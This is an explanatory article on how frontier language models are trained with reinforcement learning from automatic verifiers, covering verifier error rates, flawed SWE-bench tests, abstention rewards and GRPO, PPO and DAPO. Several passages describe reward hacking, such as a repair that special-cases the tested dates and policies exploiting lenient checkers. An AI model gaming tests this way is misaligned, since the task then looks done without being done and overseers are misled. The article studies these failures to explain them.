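# Reinforcement learning from automatic verifiers and synthetic data in the training of frontier language models

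## How a frontier language model is trained today

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible continuation. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models, and a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. For several years developers trained them mainly to predict text that people had written, then adjusted how the models responded using worked examples and human ratings. Since late 2024 developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, on tasks that a computer program can score, such as maths problems with known answers or software with tests. They also train on synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten.

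Closed laboratories publish little about how they train their models, so statements about that training usually rest on inference. The public technical detail comes mostly from academic experiments and from developers that release a report along with their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained network).

### Predicting the next token

A model works on tokens, which are chunks of text: a short word, a piece of a longer one, a comma. The larger models of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with its data and code, have a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. At every position in a text the network gives each token in the vocabulary a probability. Training compares that forecast with the token that actually came next and computes a loss:

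loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

If the network gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, rising to 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. An optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This process is called next-token pretraining, and it produces a base model.

The method needs no human labels, because the next word in each text is the answer. It also teaches far more than grammar. A network can only predict the word after "the capital of Mongolia is" if its weights hold the fact, and it can only predict the next line of a program if they hold something about what the program does. The K2 Team credits pretraining with most of its models' knowledge and general language ability. The Chinese developer DeepSeek likewise writes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that pretraining largely determines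 how well a model does on knowledge-heavy tests.

But the loss measures how likely a text is, and likely text can be wrong. If programmers often make a certain mistake in a certain kind of loop, a perfect predictor would reproduce it as often as they make it. Published text is also mostly finished work. A proof in a journal omits the failed attempts, and a code archive contains the bug fix but not the search that led to it. When a model generates text, it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any errors, and human text contains few examples of how to recover from those errors.

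The other limit is the supply of good new text, because developers can buy computers faster than people can write. Training runs also keep growing. DeepSeek trained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens and, a few months later, trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, including images. Synthetic data is one way to extend the supply.

### Examples, preferences and rewards

A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this with more next-token training, on selected prompts paired with good responses. Because SFT trains the model to imitate these responses, a person or a model has to produce them first.

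Learning from human preferences asks less of people, who only have to say which of two responses they like better. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on these choices. In the usual formulation it assigns each response a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices under the rule

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trace the standard recipe of the early years to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022: SFT first, then tuning on preferences.

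In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, and an action is a token or a call to a tool such as a search engine. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the reward is a number that scores it. The goal of training is to raise the average reward over all the prompts in the training set and all the rollouts the policy produces for them. Nobody has to supply example answers for the policy to imitate, because it generates its own attempts and the reward only grades them.

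Either a reward model or a program can grade a model's response. Lambert compares two prompts in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook. The first asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics. To score the response, a reward model has to estimate its clarity, completeness and helpfulness, none of which has a correct value. The second asks for the sum of the primes below 20. A few lines of code can extract the final number from the response, compare it with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. Such a program is called a verifier, and reinforcement learning on its output is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

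Lambert describes the core of RLVR as a short cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions and updating the weights towards the correct ones, repeated over the same questions. SFT usually passes over its examples once or twice, whereas RLVR may revisit a small set of problems hundreds or thousands of times. The update depends on the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than expected for its prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, estimates the advantage by comparing rollouts on the same prompt.

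RLVR works only if some of the model's attempts already succeed. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are 0 and the update has no success to reinforce. Lambert thinks RLVR became workable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that pretraining first had to make them good enough to succeed sometimes.

### A bug in a repository

Suppose a Python calendar library has a function that counts the days between two dates but ignores leap years. For 1 March 2023 to 1 March 2024, it returns 365 instead of 366 because it omits 29 February. A user files a bug report, and the model's task is to change the code so that the tests pass.

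DeepSeek defines a training task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. For the calendar bug, the problem is the text of the bug report. The environment is the tools, files and simulated software the model works with, here a sealed-off container with a command line and a copy of the repository (the project's folder of code). The verification system is a set of tests of two types. Fail-to-pass tests, such as one that expects 366 for the dates above, fail on the broken code and must pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests, such as one that expects 365 for the year before, already pass and must still pass after the repair, so that a repair that breaks something else receives no reward.

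In a rollout, the model might search the repository for the function, open the file, run the function on the dates in the report, edit two lines, run the tests it can find, correct a mistake and stop. The verifier then runs its own tests and returns 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. If the model makes eight attempts and three pass, the update raises the probability of the tokens and tool calls in those three and lowers the probability of those in the other five.

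The same bug could enter training in other ways. In pretraining, the model might be trained to predict the text of the repaired file. In SFT, it might imitate a recorded session in which an engineer or a stronger model found the fault. Only reinforcement learning grades the model's own attempt, and the grade covers no more than the tests do. A rollout that adds a special case returning 366 for exactly those two dates would pass the test above but leave the function broken. This is a simple example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that the task's designer did not intend.

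### The sequence of stages

Current reports agree on the broad order of training, but less on the later steps. Pretraining comes first. The K2-Horizon flagship, which has 375 billion parameters (weights), trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and other material, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for the K2-Horizon family's pretraining data. DeepSeek is more selective about model-written text. For V4.1-Flash, it filtered out output from weaker models and poor machine translation, reasoning that such text mostly repeats what the corpus already contains. The pretraining loss doesn't use verifiers, though a developer can use one beforehand to discard synthetic solutions with wrong answers.

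Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective mix of data. At this stage, the K2-Horizon flagship trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following, while the longest text it could take in at once rose from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The mix also included agent trajectories, which are records of a model working through a task with tools. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes agentic data in mid-training. A model may therefore already have trained on many records of similar tasks before reinforcement learning begins on a task like the calendar bug.

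Everything after that is post-training, where developers' methods differ. DeepSeek calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning and distillation the standard paradigm. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs or token probabilities. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or agent work, using SFT and then GRPO. It then distilled the specialists into one model. Rule-based verifiers and test cases supplied rewards for tasks that were easy to check. For other tasks, a model graded responses using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria.

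The K2 Team instead started reinforcement learning directly from the flagship's mid-trained checkpoint. It trained five specialist models, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use and scientific reasoning, and one for both following instructions and knowing when to abstain. It then merged their weights arithmetically, which took a few minutes, and tested the result. A last round of SFT addressed the weaknesses found in testing, such as difficulty with unfamiliar agent software. Post-training took 13.3 days, with 4.7 for reinforcement learning and 8.6 for SFT. Pretraining still used most of the compute.

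The effects of the separate post-training stages are easier to see in an older model, the largest from Lambert and colleagues, which has 405 billion parameters. They published its scores after SFT, after preference tuning and after RLVR.

| Benchmark | What it tests | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | school word problems | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
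| IFEval | instructions that a program can check | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | quality of chat responses | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| HumanEval+ | short programs | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| PopQA | recall of facts | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Preference tuning greatly improved chat but lowered the competition mathematics score by 3.5 points. RLVR more than recovered the loss. Recall of facts hardly changed at any stage, which fits the view that knowledge comes from pretraining. These scores come from a single training sequence, with the stages in one order. The RLVR data that the team released cover school mathematics, competition mathematics and checkable instructions, which are the skills that improved. Programming, which those data leave out, fell by a point.

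### From o1 to agents

Researchers were rewarding language models for correct answers before the method had its current name. In 2022 and 2023, research systems such as STaR, the "self-taught reasoner", had models write out their reasoning and trained them on the attempts that reached the right answer. Lambert attributes the modest influence of these methods to their not scaling as far as later ones, or to their improving mathematics and code while reducing overall performance.

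In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that produced a long stretch of reasoning before its answer. Lambert counts o1 among the first successes of training with verifiable rewards. OpenAI did not publish its training method, so outsiders cannot check how much each part contributed to the result. Two months later, the *Tülu 3* report named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3's developers had first meant to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but that name fits mathematics better than programming. The calendar bug, for example, has many correct repairs, and a test can recognise any of them.

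In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a description of its training. The description included R1-Zero, an experiment that applied reinforcement learning to a base model without SFT. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from that year, including R1's, and ten of them came with all or most of their training data. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka judged that essentially every major developer, open or proprietary, had released a reasoning variant after R1.

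By December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review of the year excerpted by Willison (2025). Karpathy wrote that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches, without anyone showing them how. He also argued that RLVR added so much capability per dollar that it absorbed compute meant for pretraining, and that 2025 therefore brought models of similar size with much longer reinforcement learning runs. This is an informed reading of companies that do not publish their compute budgets, and it does not hold for every developer, since pretraining still dominated compute at K2-Horizon.

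The early successes were mostly in mathematics and self-contained code, where a single response can be scored. From the middle of 2025, developers moved towards training agents, models that take many steps with tools before the result can be scored. Lambert's list includes synthetic agent data combined with reinforcement learning for Kimi K2 in July 2025, and large-scale agent training for MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, in December. The K2-Horizon and DeepSeek reports of 2026 both focus on agent work.

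DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash's post-training contains no new algorithm and that essentially all of the gains come from better synthetic tasks and environments. This is the company's judgement of its own pipeline, but it is consistent with the effort DeepSeek describes putting into the tasks. DeepSeek trains models to construct them, rewards the models for tasks that are both difficult and free of critical flaws, and audits each task again whenever a new training run uses it.

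## Checking an answer by program: verifiers and their errors

A verifier compares a response with something a person or a model wrote beforehand, such as a reference answer, a set of tests or a formal statement. Either the comparison or the reference can be wrong, and in both cases reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever earns the reward.

### The main kinds of exact check

In mathematics, the verifier takes the model's full response and a reference answer. The model is usually prompted to put its final answer in a marked place, often a LaTeX box. The verifier extracts this answer, removes spaces and the like, and compares it with the reference. The simplest verifiers compare the two strings character by character. Better ones parse both as mathematical expressions and compare their values. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

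This check ignores all the working before the box, and it can also reject a correct answer. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the reference answer is the fraction 448/15625 and the model answers 0.028672. The two are equal, but an exact-match checker rejects the model's answer. Units cause similar trouble. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

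For code, the verifier runs tests, as with the calendar bug. It usually returns 1 only if all of them pass, though some training pipelines reward the fraction passed. A program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs, like the repair that returns 366 for just two dates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment that used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

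Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs as code. The verifier takes a formal statement of a theorem and the model's proof. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each inference, accepts the proof only if every step follows, and the score is again 1 or 0. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If a faulty translation assumes a whole number that is both above 5 and below 3, anything follows from the contradiction, so a two-line proof earns the full reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, including statements with contradictory assumptions and others that nobody could prove.

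Format and instruction checks test whether a response meets a constraint such as "use fewer than 100 words" or "write exactly three bullet points". A program counts the words or bullet points and returns 1 if the response complies. It rarely miscounts, but 90 words of nonsense would also pass the word limit. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) used a format check as a baseline, giving a reward of 1 to any response that contained a LaTeX box, whether or not the answer was correct. The resulting model scored several points lower on mathematics benchmarks than one trained with correct reference answers.

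### True and false positives

Two numbers describe a verifier's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses it accepts. A correct response it rejects is a false negative.

A verifier with low error rates can still give most of its rewards to wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 180 of the 200 correct answers and 490 of the 9,800 wrong ones, so 490 of the 670 rewarded attempts, or about 73%, are wrong. If the model solved half its attempts, the same verifier would reward 4,500 correct answers and 250 wrong ones, and only about 5% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong.

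The first case need not train the model to be wrong, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?*. GRPO compares each reward with the average for the prompt, which here is 0.067. Correct attempts earn 0.9 on average, far above that, while wrong attempts earn 0.05, slightly below it. The update reinforces the 5% of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, but it makes the other 95% less likely, and on balance probability moves towards correct answers.

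The gap between those two averages is J = TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index. If p is the probability of a wrong response, then in the simplest version of the theory

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. Training improves the model if TPR is greater than FPR, does nothing if they are equal, and makes the model worse if FPR is greater. The formula also implies that progress is slow on problems the model nearly always fails. With the verifier above, p falls about 80 times more slowly at a 2% success rate than at 50%.

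Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. After 1,410 updates, the results were as follows.

| TPR | FPR | J | Problems solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
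| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of training matches the prediction in every row. The theory also claims that noise with positive J changes only how fast the model learns, not where it ends up, which is the claim that gives the paper its title. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have caught up. At the same J of 0.3, false positives also did more damage than false negatives.

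The result assumes that the updates are small, the rollouts come from the current policy, some attempts already succeed, and training includes no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Many developers do add such a penalty, and the theory then predicts that training settles short of perfect accuracy, at a level that depends on J. The result also assumes that the verifier's errors are random, so that every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted.

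Randomness is the least realistic of these assumptions, since a program makes the same mistake every time it checks the same response. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built predictable errors into an arithmetic checker. Rejecting correct answers written in a certain format only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid the format. Accepting any response that contained a certain word led to reward hacking, and training stalled or collapsed, depending on the word.

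Wrong reference answers also break the assumption. When a question's reference is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts one particular wrong one. J is then negative for that question, even if it is high on average. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data from some earlier studies, which had reported that models learn almost as well from wrong references as from right ones, and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, a model trained on the rest scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained on clean data. With only a tenth of the references wrong, the score fell by 1.5 points.

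Data written by people had the same problem. In a sample of 600 tasks that ask for a database query, 372 had errors. Training on the original sample gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on a corrected copy, across five base models.

### How often answer checkers are wrong

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject many correct ones. Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model. They used GPT-4o to judge which responses were correct, after confirming that its judgments closely matched human ones. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and about 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, they accepted fewer than 60%. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because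 those models solve problems whose answers have a more complicated form.

*TinyV* (2025) traces most of these false negatives to ordinary words in the response or the reference. Acceptance rates also depend on the checker's settings. An audit that Gupta and Joshi cite tested four configurations of widely used checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Two laboratories that both report using "a maths verifier" may therefore be training on quite different rewards.

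A language model can instead compare the answer with the reference. This handles odd notation better but usually accepts more wrong answers. On 500 competition problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* counted 52 false negatives and no false positives from a rule-based checker, compared with 81 false negatives and 168 false positives from a language model. However, Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics reward model that accepted just 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

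Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches by sending a response to a small language model only if the rules had rejected it. Training with this hybrid reached an average of 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 with rules alone, and took about a quarter longer. They then fine-tuned a verifier, which improved its accuracy on a fixed set of responses. But during training the policy learned to produce outputs that it wrongly accepted, and the best result was only 55.6. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore a weak predictor of how well it will work as a reward.

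The benefit of a model-based checker also depends on the data. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong checker mattered most where answers were hard to verify by rule. Such a checker helps less on competition problems with plain numerical answers.

### Flawed tests in SWE-bench

Good tests for a whole repository are harder to write than an answer key. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a real issue report with tests from the change that resolved it, and the model can't see the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject working solutions, although its breakdown also counts faults in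 the task descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue report never mentions that name, so a working repair fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One such task came from a code change that fixed three separate bugs, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

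OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. That is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents under human supervision marked 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) as broken, and human engineers marked 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Some faults made tasks easier to pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was low test coverage, so an incomplete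 repair could pass.

These are tests of finished models, but developers commonly build training tasks in the same way, from old code changes and the tests that came with them. Three experts had reviewed every SWE-bench Verified task before its release and still missed these faults, and training needs far more tasks, which leaves less time to check each one. Gupta and Joshi cite some direct evidence, a study that searched for incorrect repairs that would pass the tests. It found them for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks and for at least 25% of tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection made for training coding agents. Closed laboratories don't publish such figures for their own tasks, so any claim about their error rates is inference.

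In training, a test that no reasonable attempt can pass gives every rollout a 0, which wastes computing time but teaches the policy nothing false. A test that requires an unstated function name is worse, because it rewards the policy for guessing the name or remembering the original repair. Tests that are too lenient can be harmless if the policy doesn't learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that false positives in an existing set of tests for short Python problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20.

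### Guessing and abstaining

Even a perfect verifier can train a model to guess if it returns only 1 or 0. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores p on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above 0. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model called Beam, gives this as part of the reason models answer confidently when they are unsure.

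A common remedy is to score a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. The average reward for answering is then

p − λ(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p > λ / (1 + λ). To make abstaining the best choice below a confidence of t, the developer sets λ = t / (1 − t). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs 3, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two systems of this type. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, while Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty, since each one fixes a single threshold.

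The penalty doesn't guarantee that training will find the right balance. If a model abstains on every attempt at a question, all its rewards are 0 and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that training can collapse for reasons like this. To address the problem, Beam's developers sampled 16 responses to each candidate question, discarded questions where every response earned the same reward, and drew equally from five bands of average reward. They kept questions in the low bands only if at least one response abstained. They still describe a trade-off in which too little abstention produces confident errors and too much makes the model unhelpful.

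Another approach has the model state its confidence. In RLCR, the method of *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reward as

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. The average reward is highest when q equals p, the true chance of being right, and it then works out at p². So the model does best by reporting its confidence accurately, and it still gains from being right more often.

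The first term is essential. When *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained a model on the Brier score alone, accuracy fell almost to zero, because an empty answer with a confidence of 0 earns a perfect score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found the same when it compared several rewards. Training on the unmodified Brier score or a similar logarithmic score left less than 1% of answers correct. Modified versions of these scores left 63–72% correct, compared with 43.9% for training on correctness alone. They also cut the calibration error, measured as the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.457 to between 0.06 and 0.12. Training for calibration evidently need not reduce accuracy, though the size of the gain in one comparison may not carry over to other models.

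### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer checker gives an outcome reward, a single score for the whole response, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token in it. If a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s, it gets the correct answer, 1/4, and the update makes the crossing-out more likely along with everything else in the response. The same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. Over many problems, a sound method scores higher than a faulty one, which limits the damage. But a bad step that seldom changes the final answer loses little reward, and a blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is right a quarter of the time. Conversely, a long derivation that is valid until a slip in its last line scores 0, and the update makes all its steps less likely.

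Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, but most problems have no formal statement. For ordinary text, developers can train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In principle, it can give a faulty step a low score without lowering the scores of the other steps. It can also give credit for a good start on a problem where every attempt fails.

Scoring individual steps adds another imperfect model to training. Someone has to label the steps as right or wrong, which is slow and error-prone. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known human-labelled set, are wrong. The scores may also reflect style. In one study they describe, 43% of the reward that a policy gained from such a model disappeared when its responses were rephrased. In another, a small model trained on step scores fell from 71% to 31% on school word problems. Using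 the step scores only when every rollout had failed the answer check avoided that collapse.

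## Turning rewards into weight updates

A verifier returns one number for a whole response, and training has to turn that number into small changes to billions of weights. The common algorithms all start from the same formula, the policy gradient, and differ in how they scale and limit the updates.

### The policy gradient

Take a single prompt. The policy produces each possible response o with probability π(o), and the verifier gives that response a reward R(o). The average reward is

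J = Σ π(o) × R(o)

summed over all possible responses. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

∇J = Σ R(o) × ∇π(o)

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible responses. But calculus gives ∇π(o) = π(o) × ∇log π(o), which turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy itself generates:

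∇J = average of R(o) × ∇log π(o)

A sample of rollouts is now enough to estimate the gradient. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update raises each token's log-probability in proportion to the reward. SFT raises the same log-probabilities but gives every example the same weight. The formula doesn't use a gradient of the reward, so the verifier can be any program, including one that runs tests.

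An estimate from a few rollouts is noisy. To reduce the noise, the algorithm subtracts a baseline b, the expected reward for the prompt:

∇J = average of (R(o) − b) × ∇log π(o)

The term R(o) − b is the advantage. If the model solves a problem in 90% of its attempts, a success has an advantage of 0.1 and a failure has −0.9, so each failure has a much larger effect than each success. Subtracting the baseline b leaves the average gradient unchanged because probabilities always add up to 1. Raising some of them lowers others by the same total, so the terms containing b cancel out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the full derivation.

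### Clipped ratios and the KL penalty

The formula holds only for rollouts from the current policy. Generating rollouts is slow, so developers use each batch for several updates. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each round of R1-Zero's training produced 8,192 rollouts. The training program split them into 16 portions and updated the weights after each. By the last portion, the policy had changed 15 times since it generated the rollouts.

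Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO adapts, corrects for this with a ratio for every token:

r = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that generated the token

PPO multiplies the advantage A by this ratio, but limits how far the ratio can count:

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function limits how far one batch can move the policy by replacing any r outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and an initial probability of 0.50 contributes to the update until its probability reaches 0.60. Beyond that point the expression is constant, so its gradient is zero and the token stops contributing. A token with a negative advantage and the same initial probability stops contributing once its probability falls to 0.40.

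PPO usually estimates the advantage with a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from each point in the response. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this network is usually about as large as the policy, and the reward is hard to predict because a reasoning model may later reverse what it wrote earlier. In DeepSeek's test on competition mathematics, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its default setting but nearly matched it after DeepSeek tuned one parameter. GRPO's main benefit is therefore that it uses fewer computing resources and is easier to run.

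To penalise drift from the starting model, developers subtract a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The divergence is the average of

log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The penalty matters most with a reward model, which is accurate only on responses similar to its training data. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier removes this concern, so developers can drop the penalty and save the memory that the reference model takes up. That is too strong for verifiers with errors that a policy can exploit, such as the arithmetic checker that accepted any response containing a certain word. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek kept a weak penalty,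 with β = 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

### GRPO on eight rollouts

GRPO needs no value model. For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts and computes the advantage of rollout i as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( rᵢₜ × Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × KL

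where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i and rᵢₜ is the ratio for its token number t.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58. Each correct attempt counts three times as much as each wrong one, but there are three times as many wrong ones, so the advantages sum to zero.

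If all eight attempts are correct or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the group gives no signal.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

A prompt is useful only if its group contains both successes and failures. For a model that solves the problem with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 rollouts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 rollouts |
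|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

At a 2% pass rate, eight rollouts usually all fail, whereas 64 contain at least one success about 73% of the time. Larger groups therefore let the model learn from harder problems, but 64 rollouts take eight times as much compute per prompt as eight.

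The few public accounts of commercial practice suggest similar numbers. In January 2026, a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI published Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training environments. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some tasks at 0% become solvable as the model improves. A developer might drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

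The table explains the lower limit but not the upper one, since nearly every group is still mixed at 70%. A likelier reason for the upper limit is that the model has less to gain from a task it usually passes, so the same computing time improves it more on a harder one. The lower limit also helps exclude broken tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero may mean the task is impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. These are rules of thumb from interviews, and Barber and Denain did not test them in training runs.

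### Entropy collapse and DAPO

DeepSeek published the main formula behind R1, but other groups struggled to reproduce its results. In one attempt, described in *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran plain GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter base model. The trained model scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. The researchers then made several changes, which raised the score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

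One problem in the early runs was entropy collapse. Entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible tokens, fell quickly, and the rollouts for some prompts became nearly identical. Such rollouts contain few new approaches to reinforce, and they tend to pass or fail together.

The developers traced this partly to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it drops out of the update. A token at 0.90 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, so clipping holds back rare tokens but not common ones. DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, because loosening the lower one would let training push rare tokens towards zero. DeepSeek set ε much higher, to 10, in the first reinforcement learning stage for R1. It found that low values dropped too many tokens from the update and hurt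 performance, while high values risked instability.

DAPO also discards every group in which all rollouts pass or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. This dynamic sampling requires more rollouts, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns. The DAPO developers argue that the longest rollouts usually determine how long generation takes, so some extra short ones need not slow it down. In their runs, training reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling.

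The developers also changed how training treats responses that hit the length limit. GRPO's usual setup penalises these as failures, even if the reasoning was sound up to the cutoff. The developers first left such responses out of the update, then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480.

| Training method, with changes added in order | AIME 2024 |
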